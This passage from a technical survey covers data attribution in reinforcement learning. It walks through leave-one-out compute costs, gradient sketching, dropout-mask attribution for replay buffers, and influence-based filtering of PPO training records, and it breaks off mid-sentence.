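In one task, a simulated lunar lander, Hu and colleagues trained a PPO agent for 150 rounds with 2,048 records in each. A run used 307,200 environment steps and took about 329 seconds. Measuring the recollection effect of every record in the first round with five random seeds would take 2,048 × 5 = 10,240 runs, plus five with nothing removed. Each run would collect 149 new rounds of data, bringing the total to about 3.1 billion environment steps, roughly ten thousand times as many as the original run. The work would take 39 days on one machine. Covering the records of all 150 rounds would take about eight years, even if each rerun started from the round that contained the removed record.

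A simulator generates environment steps quickly, but a physical robot taking 50 steps a second would need almost two years to collect the 3.1 billion steps for the first round alone.

Language model training uses fewer samples per round, but each run takes longer. Hu and colleagues used RLHF to train a model with 2.7 billion parameters to write less toxic text. Training had 109 rounds of 256 responses and took about 2.7 hours on a server with four A100 GPUs. Retraining without each first-round response in turn, again with five seeds, would take 143 days on the same server. Running these experiments in parallel would shorten the wait but not reduce the total computation.

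### How many seeds a small effect needs

Five seeds are probably far too few. A single record's effect has to stand out against the variation between seeds. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the final return across seeds and $\delta$ the effect of removing the record. If we average $m$ runs with the record and $m$ without it, the difference between the averages has a standard error of $\sigma\sqrt{2/m}$. For an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level, we need

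$$m \approx 16\left(\frac{\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2.$$

Halving the effect therefore quadruples the number of seeds.

| Effect of one record, as a fraction of $\sigma$ | Seeds needed with and without the record | Runs needed for 2,048 records |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 33,000 |
| 0.5 | 64 | 131,000 |
| 0.1 | 1,600 | 3.3 million |
| 0.01 | 160,000 | 330 million |

By the same formula, five seeds reliably detect only effects of about 1.8$\sigma$ or more. Multiple testing is also a problem, since a 5% threshold applied to 2,048 records would flag about 100 of them even if none had any effect.

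Real effects are likely to be near the bottom of the table. In the lunar-lander task, PPO passes over the buffer ten times in batches of 64, so each record is used in 10 of the round's 320 gradient steps and is one of 64 records in each of those steps. Working with replay buffers, Hiraoka and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that a single experience had a negligible influence on performance, so they scored experiences in groups of 5,000. Removing a group has a larger effect but doesn't show which of its members mattered.

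Using the same seeds for the runs with and without the record can reduce the number of seeds needed. If the returns of paired runs have a correlation of $c$, that number is multiplied by $1-c$, so a correlation of 0.9 would save 90% of the runs. In online training, however, a slightly different policy will eventually choose a different action from the same random number, and the two runs will then visit different states and collect different data. The correlation is likely to fall as the number of remaining rounds grows, so pairing is likely to help least when the reruns are longest.

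### Per-sample gradients

Gradient methods don't require reruns, but they usually leave out the sampling effect. They also need a gradient for each sample, while ordinary training needs only the sum over a batch and so never has to store the gradients separately.

Storing the gradients is easy for small networks. The lunar-lander agent has roughly 10,000 parameters, so 2,048 gradients at four bytes per number take up about 80 megabytes. A single gradient for the 2.7-billion-parameter language model takes up 5.4 gigabytes, even at two bytes per number. The gradients for one round of 256 responses would need 1.4 terabytes, more than four times the combined memory of the server's GPUs.

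TracIn also requires these gradients at every step that used the sample. Hu and colleagues reduced this computation in their filtering experiments by scoring each record only once, with the parameters from the start of the round. This avoids an additional training pass, but the scores don't reflect anything that changes during the round. At the start, the policy being updated is the same one that collected the data, so every probability ratio is exactly 1 and clipping affects no record. A record that reaches the clipping limit after the first pass and stays there contributes nothing in the other nine passes, but it gets the same score as if it had not been clipped.

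The "ghost" dot product, which Hu and colleagues also used, gives the inner product of two gradients without forming either one. For a linear layer, a sample's gradient is the outer product $b a^\top$, where $a$ is the input to the layer and $b$ is the gradient of the sample's objective with respect to the layer's output. For two samples,

$$\langle b a^\top,\ b' a'^\top \rangle = (a \cdot a')\,(b \cdot b').$$

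For example, let $a = (1, 2)$, $b = (3, 0)$, $a' = (2, 1)$ and $b' = (1, 1)$. The two dot products are 4 and 3, so their product is 12. Writing out both 2-by-2 gradients, multiplying them entry by entry and summing the results gives the same number. In a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the gradient has 16.8 million entries, while $a$ and $b$ together have 8,192.

A response has one pair of vectors for each token, and its gradient is the sum of their outer products. The inner product of two responses is then

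$$\sum_t \sum_s (a_t \cdot a'_s)\,(b_t \cdot b'_s).$$

This is exact apart from rounding, but it saves less space as responses get longer. For the layer above, the vectors for 45 tokens take up about 2% as much space as the gradient. At 2,048 tokens, they take up just as much. The number of token pairs also grows with the product of the two lengths. Because the method leaves no gradient to reuse, explaining a different target later requires another backward pass. These drawbacks are small with short responses, and scoring a round of the toxicity experiment took 2.15 seconds.

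### Projections and sketches

Researchers can use random projection to compress gradients they want to keep for later comparisons. They multiply each gradient $g$, which has $d$ entries, by a random matrix $P$ with $k$ rows, where $k$ is much smaller than $d$, and store only the $k$ results. If the entries of $P$ are independent normal numbers with mean 0 and variance $1/k$, the inner product $\langle Pg, Pg' \rangle$ equals $\langle g, g' \rangle$ on average. For two nearly perpendicular gradients of length 1, the typical error is about $1/\sqrt{k}$.

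With $k$ = 8,192, for example, 19,000 gradients from a model with 1.5 billion parameters would shrink from 57 terabytes to 0.3 gigabytes. The typical error in a similarity would be 0.011, so two samples whose true similarities to the target are 0.217 and 0.216 could easily swap ranks. The projection also takes a lot of compute, about as much arithmetic per gradient as a forward and backward pass over 2,700 tokens.

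*Sparse* projection reduces this work by projecting only a random subset of the gradient's entries. *Data-Efficient RLVR via Off-Policy Influence Guidance* tested it on the gradients of 50 prompts by measuring how many of each gradient's nearest 10% were still among its nearest 10% after compression. Projecting the full gradients preserved only about 13% of these neighbours, barely better than chance, while projecting a random tenth of the entries preserved nearly 80%. The pattern was the same for a model with 3 billion parameters.

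Throwing away 90% of the entries shouldn't improve the ranking, so something must have gone wrong with the full projection. The paper hypothesizes that rounding errors in 16-bit arithmetic built up over more than a billion entries and that sparsity filtered out much of this noise. That seems plausible, and repeating the full projection in 32-bit arithmetic would test it. If the hypothesis is right, sparsity is partly a workaround for low precision. Sparsity also has a drawback, because when a few entries account for most of the inner product, a random subset will usually miss them.

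Even with sparse projection, scoring about 19,000 prompts took 1.2 hours on eight H100 GPUs. The 200 training steps that followed took 5.2 hours.

CountSketch, a method from data-stream algorithms, compresses a gradient using all of its entries. It randomly assigns each entry to one of $k$ buckets, gives it a random sign and adds up the signed entries in each bucket. This takes one addition per entry, instead of the $k$ multiplications per entry that a full projection takes. Every gradient has to use the same buckets and signs.

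The inner product of $g = (3, 1, -2, 4)$ and $g' = (1, 0, 2, 1)$ is 3. Suppose the first and third entries go in bucket 1, the other two go in bucket 2, and the third entry's sign is reversed. Adding up each bucket gives the sketches $(5, 5)$ and $(-1, 1)$, whose inner product is 0. The average over all random choices of buckets and signs would be 3. The error in this example comes from collisions, where different entries share a bucket. More buckets make collisions rarer, and the average squared error is no larger than for a full random projection with the same $k$. A single collision can still cause a large error when a few entries are much larger than the rest.

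### Generating responses compared with learning from them

Rerunning training with newly collected data requires generating new responses, as does computing some influence scores. Published findings appear to differ on how long this takes. Hu and colleagues describe generation as light compared with training in their RLHF task, whereas *Data-Efficient RLVR via Off-Policy Influence Guidance* found that it took almost nine times as long as the forward and backward passes. Jiang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2026), in *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds*, found that generation took at least half of GRPO training time at every batch size they tried.

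| Work | Model size (parameters) | Longest response | Hardware | Generation time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | 2.7 billion | 30 tokens | Server with four A100s | 1.59 seconds (including scoring), against 85.56 for optimization |
| *Data-Efficient RLVR via Off-Policy Influence Guidance* | 1.5 billion | 8,192 tokens | Eight H100s for the paper's other timings | 319.80 seconds, against 35.91 for forward and backward passes |
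| Jiang and colleagues | 1.5 billion | 2,560 tokens | Four A40s | At least half of training time |

Response length probably explains most of the difference. A language model generates one token at a time, and the hardware must read the model's weights from memory again for each one. A response of 8,192 tokens therefore needs 273 times as many consecutive steps as one of 30. During optimization, the whole response already exists, so the hardware can process all its tokens in parallel.

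Jiang and colleagues also varied response length at a fixed batch size and found that the time to generate and check responses grew faster than the length. The training times in *Data-Efficient RLVR via Off-Policy Influence Guidance* fit this pattern. With a 2,048-token limit, a complete training step for the 1.5-billion-parameter model took about 94 seconds on average, less than a third of the time that generation alone took with an 8,192-token limit.

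The optimization settings contribute too. Hu and colleagues made four passes over 256 responses with a batch size of one, so each round required 1,024 updates. Larger batches would probably have used the GPUs more efficiently and reduced the 85.56 seconds. The hardware also differed, but the ratio of generation time to optimization time differs almost 500-fold between the first two rows, far too much for the choice of GPU to explain.

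Generation takes little of a training round's time when responses are short, but most of it when they are long chains of reasoning. With long responses, a leave-one-out rerun would also spend most of its time on generation. This is why *Data-Efficient RLVR via Off-Policy Influence Guidance* scores prompts with old responses. Filtering responses just before the update saves only optimization time. Discarding half of them would save nearly half of a round's time in the toxicity task, but only about 5% with the 8,192-token timings.

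### Dropout masks for replay buffers

For off-policy agents, the compute needed for leave-one-out grows quadratically with the number of training steps, because the replay buffer typically gains one experience per step. After $I$ steps it holds about $I$ experiences, and retraining once without each of them takes about $I^2$ steps in total, or a trillion for a run of a million steps.

Hiraoka and colleagues developed Policy Iteration with Turn-over Dropout (PIToD) to avoid this retraining. Their agent has a policy and a Q-function, which predicts the return from taking a given action in a given state. Each consists of 20 small networks whose outputs are combined. Every group of 5,000 experiences has a fixed random mask that switches on about half of these networks, and training on the group updates only those. To estimate what the agent would be like without the group, PIToD flips the mask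 and runs the other half. The score is

$$L(\text{flipped mask}) - L(\text{all networks}),$$

where $L$ is a measure of performance such as the average return. Here a positive score means that the agent does better without the group, the reverse of the sign convention for influence scores used so far.

The separation is imperfect. Suppose there are four networks, and group A trains networks 1 and 2 while group B trains networks 2 and 3. Flipping A's mask leaves only networks 3 and 4, so it also removes one of the two networks that learned from B. A can still affect network 3 indirectly, because updates on B use target values computed from networks 2 and 3 together, and network 2 has learned from A.

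Hiraoka and colleagues proved that a group's gradients don't affect the flipped networks if the networks under each mask depend almost entirely on their own group. This condition can't be close to true in practice. In the longest runs, 300 groups shared 20 networks, so each network trained on about 150 of them.

The accuracy test checked whether the scores had the right sign, since networks that trained on an experience should fit it better than networks that didn't. On four simulated robot tasks, this held for more than 90% of experiences in the Q-function, compared with 50% by chance. For the policy, the figure was above 70% on Hopper (a one-legged robot), above 80% on two other tasks and above 90% on Humanoid. These results show that the masks separate experiences to some extent, but not that the scores match the effects of retraining, because the paper only estimated how long leave-one-out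 would take and didn't run it.

On Humanoid, PIToD took about 140,000 seconds, or a little over a day and a half. Leave-one-out would have taken an estimated 462 days if it removed experiences in groups of 5,000, and more than 6,000 years if it removed them one at a time.

*Which Experiences Are Influential for Your Agent?* (Hiraoka, Onishi and Tsuruoka, 2023) describes an earlier version that gave every experience its own mask and scored each one in less than 10 milliseconds on average. Training a single agent for 100,000 environment steps took about 8,000 seconds, so retraining once for each experience left out would have taken 25 years. This version kept 90% of each masked layer active because stronger masking hurt learning. But any two masks then agreed on about 82% of their elements, compared with 50% when half of each layer is active, which made it harder to separate one experience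 from another.

Hiraoka and colleagues also used the scores to repair agents. They trained ten agents on each task, took the two with the lowest returns and switched each to the flipped mask that most improved its return. On Hopper, the average return rose from about 1,000 to more than 3,000. Some harmful experiences came from the robot stumbling or falling. On Humanoid, similar repairs to the Q-function reduced its estimation error late in training from about 30 to about 20.

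These improvements are useful, but they are weaker evidence about attribution. The procedure tries many halves of the agent and keeps the best one, which might raise the return even if the removed group didn't cause the problem. Trying the same number of random masks would help separate the two explanations. The search also took up to 3 million additional environment interactions, twice as many as the longest training runs used.

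A test with a known cause is more informative. On eight other simulated control tasks, Hiraoka and colleagues inserted 5,000 corrupted experiences halfway through training, with rewards multiplied by −100. PIToD identified them as strongly influential on the Q-function's fit in seven of the tasks, although such extreme rewards should be easy to find. The scores for the Q-function's estimation error were harder to interpret, because the corrupted experiences appeared to reduce the error. Hiraoka and colleagues suggest that the corrupted experiences interfered with learning from other experiences.

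PIToD's counterfactual is closest to a replay effect, with every use of a group removed. All 20 networks choose the agent's actions during training, including those that learned from the group, so the group still affects which experiences later enter the buffer, and the flipped networks train on those experiences. PIToD's networks also train on the buffer as it grows, whereas the leave-one-out procedure it is meant to approximate uses the complete final buffer from the first step. The masks also change how the agent learns, so a group that harms a PIToD agent may not harm an ordinary agent trained on the same task.

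## Attribution within one training round

Within a single training round, the dataset is fixed because PPO collects the whole buffer before its first update. Leaving a record out of the updates can't change the data for the rest of the round, so replay and recollection are equivalent and TracIn applies without modification. Hu and colleagues built their framework on this observation. The framework estimates which records in the latest buffer most helped and most harmed the policy at its current stage of training.

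### Two target functions

The framework scores individual records, with one target function for explaining a decision and another for explaining performance. The first is the log-probability of a chosen action in a chosen state:

$$f^{\text{action}}(\theta) = \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s).$$

A positive score here means only that the record made the action more likely, whether or not the action was a good one.

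Performance is harder because the expected return depends on episodes that a changed policy would generate, and the buffer doesn't contain them. The second target is therefore a stand-in, the log-probability of each action weighted by its advantage:

$$f^{\text{return}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big(\log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, \hat A_{\text{ref}}(s,a)\big).$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference policy that supplies the states and actions. The target rises when the policy makes actions with positive advantages more likely and actions with negative advantages less likely. If the reference policy is the current policy and the advantages are exact, the gradient of $f^{\text{return}}$ points in the direction that increases expected return fastest. This follows from the policy gradient theorem, on which PPO is also based. The value of $f^{\text{return}}$ is not a return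 and means little by itself.

A record's score $I_i$ is its TracIn score over the round's gradient steps, without the learning rate. A constant learning rate would scale every score equally.

### The buffer as its own validation set

In supervised learning, the target usually comes from clean held-out data. For filtering, Hu and colleagues instead compute $f^{\text{return}}$ on the same buffer they are scoring, which requires no extra environment steps. The buffer is a fresh sample from the current policy, as the policy gradient theorem requires.

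This choice gives the score a simple form. At the start of the round every probability ratio is 1, and the gradient of the ratio is then just $\nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i)$. The gradient of a record's objective is therefore $g_i = \hat A_i \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i)$. Averaging this over the buffer gives exactly the gradient of $f^{\text{return}}$. If we leave aside the value function's loss and any rescaling of the advantages, the score at the start of the round is

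$$I_i = g_i \cdot \bar g, \qquad \bar g = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} g_j.$$

A record scores above zero if its own update agrees with the buffer's average update, and below zero if it opposes it.

Suppose an agent stands in a corridor where moving right leads to the goal and moving left leads away from it. The policy has one parameter, the logit of moving right, and both moves currently have probability 0.5. The gradient of the log-probability is then 0.5 for a move right and −0.5 for a move left. The buffer holds six records from this state, one of which has an advantage with the wrong sign.

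| Action | Advantage estimate | Records | Gradient of each record | Score of each record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | +1 | 3 | +0.5 | +0.175 |
| Left | −1 | 2 | +0.5 | +0.175 |
| Left | +0.8 (wrong sign) | 1 | −0.4 | −0.14 |

The average gradient is (5 × 0.5 − 0.4)/6 = 0.35. A correct record scores 0.35 × 0.5 = 0.175, and the wrong one scores 0.35 × (−0.4) = −0.14.

If the target were instead the log-probability of moving right, its gradient would be 0.5, so the correct records would score 0.25 and the wrong one −0.2. The two leftward moves with negative advantages count as much as the rightward moves with positive ones, because making one action less likely makes the other more likely.

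The method can miss a wrong advantage because each record contributes to the average it is compared with. If no other record affects the same parameters, the record's score is $\lVert g_i \rVert^2/n$, which is positive however wrong the advantage is. Neural networks share parameters between states, so other records usually provide some check, but this check is likely to be weak in states the agent has rarely visited.

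### Wrong advantages in the most harmful records

Hu and colleagues looked at the lowest-scoring records in FrozenLake, where an agent crosses a 4-by-4 grid without falling into holes. The reward is 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. In rounds 2, 5 and 10, the lowest-scoring records assigned positive advantages to moves away from the goal and negative advantages to moves towards it, so training on them would encourage bad moves and discourage good ones.

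Hu and colleagues checked the advantages against Monte Carlo estimates, which average observed returns and don't rely on the value function. They estimated a move's advantage as the average return after making it from a given square, minus the average return from that square overall. The most harmful records tended to have advantages with the opposite sign from these estimates, and the difference was often large.

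Such errors can arise in FrozenLake, where every reward is zero until the agent reaches the goal. Before then, the surprise at each step is just $\gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$. Suppose a half-trained value function assigns 0.30 to the agent's square and 0.36 to a square further from the goal. With a discount of 0.99, stepping back to that square produces a surprise of 0.99 × 0.36 − 0.30 = +0.056, and PPO will tend to reinforce the step.

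The form of the score partly explains this finding. Reversing the sign of a record's advantage reverses its gradient, so a wrong-signed record among many correct ones from similar states has to score below zero. But a record with a perfectly accurate advantage can also score below zero if learning from it moves shared parameters in a direction that conflicts with the updates from most of the buffer. A low score is therefore a good reason to check a record's advantage, but it doesn't establish that the advantage is wrong.

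### How the records behind an action change

The other target function can track one action through training. Hu and colleagues did this in Highway, a driving simulator in which the agent tries to go fast without hitting other cars. In each round, they examined the top records, those that raised the action's probability the most. They describe three phases.

In the first phase, the top records have either the same action and a positive advantage or a different action and a negative advantage. Their situations need not resemble the one being explained, so the agent seems to be learning that the action is good in general. In the second phase, records from similar situations rise to the top, so the agent appears to be learning when the action is good. In the third, training has nearly converged and noise dominates the scores.

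To measure this, Hu and colleagues treated the records with positive scores as points in a graph and linked each to its nearest neighbours. The weight $w_{ij}$ of a link is close to 1 for similar records and falls towards 0 for dissimilar ones. With the scores scaled so that the largest is 1, the roughness of the graph is

$$\frac{\sum_{\text{links}} w_{ij}\, d_{ij}^2}{\sum_{\text{links}} w_{ij}},$$

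where $d_{ij}$ is the difference between the scores of the two linked records. Roughness is high when similar records have very different scores. Take two similar records joined by a weight of 0.9 and a third joined to each of them by 0.1. If the similar pair scores 1.0 and 0.9 and the third record scores 0.1, the roughness is 0.14. If we swap the last two scores, so that the similar records now have 1.0 and 0.1, it rises to 0.72.

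Roughness started high, fell sharply in the second phase and then fluctuated slightly. The same pattern appeared in Acrobot, where the agent swings a two-part pendulum up to a target height. Changing the number of neighbours from 20 to 100 made little difference.

The measure uses the network from the end of training to determine which records are similar, which complicates its interpretation. As the policy being scored becomes more like that final network, its gradients should align better with those similarities, and this alone could reduce the roughness. The second phase may therefore reflect a general change in the network's internal features as well as anything specific to the chosen action. Measuring similarity from the raw observations would be one way to test this.

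### Removing the negative records from one round

If the scores are right, training without the harmful records should produce a better policy. To test this, Hu and colleagues took the policy from the start of a round, removed every record with a negative score for $f^{\text{return}}$, and repeated the round's training on the rest. They compared the resulting policy's test return with that of the policy trained on the whole buffer. Each round was a separate experiment, so gains couldn't build up from one to the next.

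In four environments, with three random seeds, filtering mostly raised the return. Removing a similar number of records at random mostly lowered it, so the benefit doesn't come from having less data. This is good evidence that the negative records do harm as a group. It is weaker evidence that individual scores are accurate, because a filter that was wrong about a third of the records could still improve the return.

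The most informative exception came in round 9 of Highway. Standard PPO got worse around that point, and filtering reduced the return further.

### Iterative influence-based filtering

Iterative influence-based filtering (IIF) applies the same idea in every round:

1. The current policy collects a buffer of rollouts.
2. The algorithm scores each record against $f^{\text{return}}$, using the policy from the start of the round.
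3. It discards the lowest-scoring $p$% of the records with negative scores.
4. PPO trains on the remaining records, and the updated policy collects the next buffer.

The discard fraction $p$ applies only to the negative records. If 1,000 of the 2,048 records in a buffer have negative scores, $p = 12.5$ removes the 125 lowest-scoring records, about 6% of the buffer, and $p = 100$ removes all 1,000.

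Hu and colleagues compared IIF with standard PPO on six control tasks. They found the first round in which each algorithm reached a given level of return. For example, if PPO first reached its best return in round 100 and IIF matched it in round 60, IIF would have needed 40% fewer rounds. By this measure, IIF needed 20% to 67% fewer rounds than PPO. It also ended with a higher return in almost every task, while random filtering did significantly worse than PPO.

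| Task | Goal | Environment steps in a full run | Discard fraction $p$ | Time saved in matching PPO's best return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake | Cross a grid without falling into holes | 102,400 | 50% | 31% |
| Acrobot | Swing a pendulum up to a target height | 102,400 | 50% | 55% |
| MiniGrid | Reach a location while seeing only nearby squares | 81,920 | 12.5% | 72% |
| Highway | Drive fast without collisions | 204,800 | 50% | 60% |
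| LunarLander | Land a spacecraft on a pad | 307,200 | 12.5% | 44% |
| BipedalWalker | Walk over rough ground without falling | 1,024,000 | 6.25% | 29% |

Nearly all of the time saved on LunarLander comes from needing fewer rounds. Scoring the buffer takes 0.13 seconds per round, and training on fewer records saves 0.20 seconds. Over all 150 rounds, IIF takes 319 seconds and PPO takes 329, but IIF matches PPO's best return after 184 seconds.

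The saving in rounds at PPO's best return can make a slightly better algorithm look much better, because PPO may reach 99% of that return early and spend many rounds on the last 1%. The average saving over many levels of return is less affected, and on LunarLander it was 28%, compared with 42% at PPO's best return. Hu and colleagues also tried several values of $p$ and reported the best one for each task, and the savings don't include the runs needed to find it. In a later comparison by Liu and colleagues, using a version of PPO with a KL penalty instead of clipping, IIF needed less data than PPO on all six tasks but took more computing time on two.

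Some of the gain may also come from larger updates. In the corridor example, discarding the wrong record raises the average gradient from 0.35 to 0.5, and the total gradient over one pass rises from 2.1 to 2.5 even though the buffer is smaller. A filter that removes records opposing the direction the buffer already favours will always lengthen the step in that direction. Random filtering doesn't control for this, but comparing IIF with PPO at a higher learning rate would.

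### Why not discard every negative record?

Hu and colleagues found that discarding every negative record was often too aggressive, although it would be the best policy if the records' effects added together. Here is the average saving in rounds for four tasks at different values of $p$.

| Discard fraction $p$ | FrozenLake | Acrobot | MiniGrid | LunarLander |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 23.5% | 29.2% | 67.5% | 28.2% |
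| 25% | 30.5% | 35.1% | 60.3% | 22.7% |
| 50% | 33.7% | 36.7% | 67.0% | 10.2% |
| 100% | 32.7% | 35.0% | 75.4% | 8.9% |

Only LunarLander has a clear penalty for discarding everything. In FrozenLake and Acrobot, the difference between discarding 50% and 100% is smaller than the variation between seeds, and in MiniGrid discarding everything produced the largest average saving. The case against discarding everything therefore depends largely on other results from the same runs, in which it made training less stable and final returns worse. Almost any amount of filtering was still better than none.

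Hu and colleagues attribute the problem to interactions between records. They cite Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, who studied these interactions in linear regression, where the effect of removing any group of samples has an exact formula. Suppose the data contain $c$ copies of one sample, each with leverage $h$, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly a sample pulls the fitted line towards itself. The effect of removing all the copies, divided by the effect of removing one, is

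$$\frac{c\,(1-h)}{1-ch}.$$

With two copies and a leverage of 0.4, removing both has 1.2/0.2 = 6 times the effect of removing one. In other cases, removing either of two samples alone may help, yet removing both helps less than removing just one of them. *Most Influential Subset Selection* found better groups by rescoring the remaining samples after each removal, whereas IIF scores the buffer once per round.

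The regression formula doesn't carry over directly, because it describes a model trained to its optimum. In a single small gradient step on the whole buffer, the effects of records add up, but PPO takes hundreds of steps in a round, and this makes the records interact. Suppose 80% of records push some shared parameter up and 20%, from a different situation, push it down equally hard, and all the advantages are correct. The average update is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 upward. As the parameter rises, the first group's push would normally weaken and the second's would strengthen, so training would settle on a compromise. If we remove the second group at the start because its scores are negative, nothing stops the parameter from rising too far.

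This fits Hu and colleagues' explanation for the differences between tasks. They suggest that simple environments produce many redundant records, so a heavy filter loses little, while in more complex environments it also discards slightly useful records.

### Filtering by advantage error or TD error

Since the worst records tend to have wrong advantages, a simpler filter could target those errors directly. Hu and colleagues tried two such rules, both limited to records whose advantage $\hat A$ has the opposite sign to its Monte Carlo estimate $\bar A$. One rule discards the records with the largest difference between the two numbers, and the other discards those with the most negative product. For example, suppose one record has $\bar A = 0.1$ and $\hat A = -0.9$, and another has $\bar A = 0.5$ and $\hat A = -0.4$. The first rule would discard the first record (a difference of 1.0 against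 0.9), and the second rule would discard the second (a product of −0.20 against −0.09).

In FrozenLake, the agent learned about as fast with either rule as with IIF and reached a similar final return. This is stronger evidence for the diagnosis than the ranking is, because removing wrong-signed records without using gradients was enough to reproduce the improvement. In MiniGrid, however, both rules did worse than standard PPO. The agent there rarely repeats the same action in the same state often enough for a reliable Monte Carlo estimate, so the rules may have discarded the wrong records. Hu and colleagues also suggest that gradients capture kinds of harm other than advantage errors. The MiniGrid result is consistent with either explanation.

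Another comparison used the temporal-difference (TD) error, the one-step surprise $\delta_t$ from the advantage calculation. Off-policy agents often learn faster when they replay surprising experiences more frequently. Hu and colleagues adapted this idea to PPO by ranking the records in the buffer by the size of their TD error and sampling each with probability proportional to $(1/\text{rank})^{0.6}$. The record with the largest TD error is then about 63 times as likely to be drawn as the 1,000th.

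This almost matched IIF in FrozenLake, but in LunarLander it learned more slowly than standard PPO and varied more between runs. A large TD error can mean that the agent has something to learn or that the value function is wrong. Hu and colleagues think this noise is worse in PPO because its buffer is small and recent, while a replay buffer is large and varied. The rule also ignores the direction of the update, so it would give extra weight to a wrong-signed record with a large error, the kind of record IIF tries to remove.

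### Judging noisy advantages with noisy advantages

Using $f^{\text{return}}$ to find bad advantages is somewhat circular, since the target is built from the same advantages. Hu and colleagues reply that individual errors matter much less once they are combined into a single gradient. They also point out that the target closely matches PPO's objective. If the buffer is good enough for PPO to improve the policy, it should also be good enough for identifying the records that hold the policy back.

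The reply works well when errors are independent and the correct records outweigh the wrong ones, as in the corridor example. But errors in the value function are often shared across records. If the function undervalues one square, every record of a move into that square gets too low an advantage.

Suppose this happens to the square on the right, so that the three moves to the right have advantages of −1 instead of +1. The other three records are unchanged. The average gradient becomes (−1.5 + 1.0 − 0.4)/6 = −0.15, which favours moving left. The three wrong records for moving right score +0.075 each, and the two correct records for moving left score −0.075 each. Discarding every record with a negative score would remove the only two correct records in the buffer and change the average gradient to −0.475, making the mistake about three times as strong.

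The failure in round 9 of Highway is consistent with this. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the scores can become unreliable when PPO stops improving. They argue that filtering still helps over a full run if the overall trend is upward, and their results on the six tasks support that. However, the scores are least trustworthy when training is going wrong, which is when a developer would most want a diagnosis. The Monte Carlo check avoids this weakness because it uses observed returns, but it is practical only when the agent visits the same states repeatedly.

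### Later rounds and other optimizers

Hu and colleagues say one limitation of their framework is that its scores have no clear counterfactual meaning. A score of −0.14 measures only how well two gradients align, and doesn't predict how much the return would rise if someone retrained without the record.

The scores also leave out effects after the round ends. Even Rege's depth-$L$ truncation, which limits how long later data can change in response to an update, follows the update's effect on the policy to the end of training. A local score can therefore have the wrong sign over a longer period. In LunarLander, Liu and colleagues found records that helped steady the spacecraft and were useful in the long run, but looked harmful over a short window. They also found that local scores tend to overrate records from late in an episode. *Non-Local Data Attribution for On-policy Reinforcement Learning*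 covers a longer period by defining the target with later rollouts from a better policy.

The remaining problem is that TracIn assumes stochastic gradient descent (SGD), where each step follows the gradient directly. Large networks are usually trained with Adam, which keeps running averages of past gradients and divides each parameter's step by the typical size of its gradient. This scaling can change the sign of a record's score. If the target's gradient is (1, 1) and a record's is (3, −1), their inner product is 2, so the record appears helpful. But if the typical gradient sizes for the two parameters are 10 and 1, Adam's scaling changes the calculation to 3/10 − 1/1 = −0.7, and the record appears harmful.

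Deng, Hu and colleagues measured this error for AdamW, a common variant of Adam, in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (2026). They compared estimated scores with the true effect of leaving a sample out of one training step. For GPT-2, a small language model, a method that assumed SGD had a rank correlation of 0.43 with the true effects at one learning rate. Accounting for AdamW raised it to 0.83. For a small image network, the correlation rose from 0.12 to 0.51. These were supervised tasks, and the method they corrected also follows a sample's effect through later training steps, so the error in IIF could be quite different in size. They also found that the remaining error grows with the learning rate and with the number of steps between a sample's use and the end of training, which favours short windows such as a single round.

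Of the six control tasks, only BipedalWalker used Adam. Hu and colleagues trained the other five with SGD, so the scores for those tasks don't have this error. But the PPO baseline for those five tasks also used SGD, although their software's default is Adam. The savings on those tasks are therefore relative to an unusual version of PPO, and could be smaller or larger with Adam.

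## Attribution across several training rounds

In LunarLander, Liu and colleagues found records that looked harmful within one round but helped over several. They removed individual records and measured the change in the target after different numbers of rounds, which they call the attribution horizon. A filter such as IIF, which is based only on effects within one round, can therefore discard records that would have helped later and keep some that will do harm.

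### Leave-one-out with the later buffers fixed

The simplest way to extend attribution across several rounds is to leave the data from later rounds unchanged. *Non-Local Data Attribution for On-policy Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 workshop paper, calls the resulting measure replay-LOO. It removes a record, trains through the logged buffers of the following rounds and compares the final policy with the original one. Because the buffers are fixed, this amounts to supervised training on a long, ordered dataset, so methods that trace a sample through later training steps apply directly.

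The target uses rollouts from a later, better policy. This avoids one weakness of scoring a buffer against itself, where a shared error in the advantages can make the correct records look harmful. A better policy has usually learned from more data, so its value function should be more accurate, though not necessarily in every state.

The paper reports a strong correlation between its scores and the measured effects of removing records and retraining. Training again on data selected from existing buffers using the scores also made learning more sample-efficient without new environment steps. However, the retraining replayed recorded data, so it remains unclear how well the scores would predict the effects of removing records in a run that collects its own data.

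### From RL-LOO to RL-IF

Liu and colleagues then defined a recollection version, RL-LOO. If $z$ is one use of one record and $\theta_T^{-z}$ are the final parameters of a run that skips it and collects its own later data, then

$$\text{RL-LOO}(z) = f(\theta_T) - f(\theta_T^{-z}).$$

A positive RL-LOO value means that the record helped. The target $f$ is $f^{\text{return}}$, with the final policy as the reference policy. If the advantages are exact and the parameters change only slightly, RL-LOO is approximately proportional to the expected return that the final policy would lose without the record. Single-round scores lack this counterfactual meaning.

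RL-IF estimates RL-LOO without rerunning training. It follows a small change in the parameters, $\Delta$, from the step where the record was used to the end of training. Suppose each step averages the loss gradients of $b$ records and has learning rate $\eta$. Skipping $z$ changes the parameters at that step by

$$\Delta = \frac{\eta}{b}\,\nabla \ell(\theta, z),$$

which undoes the record's own push.

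At the next step of the same round, the data are unchanged but the gradients are evaluated at slightly different parameters. Differentiating the update gives

$$\Delta_{\text{new}} = A\,\Delta_{\text{old}}, \qquad A = I - \frac{\eta}{b}\sum_x \nabla^2 \ell(\theta, x).$$

The matrix $A$ represents the optimization effect. Where the loss curves upwards, $A$ shrinks the difference between the two runs because both are moving towards the same minimum.

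In later rounds the data change too, so RL-IF also differentiates the probability of collecting each record. It uses the identity

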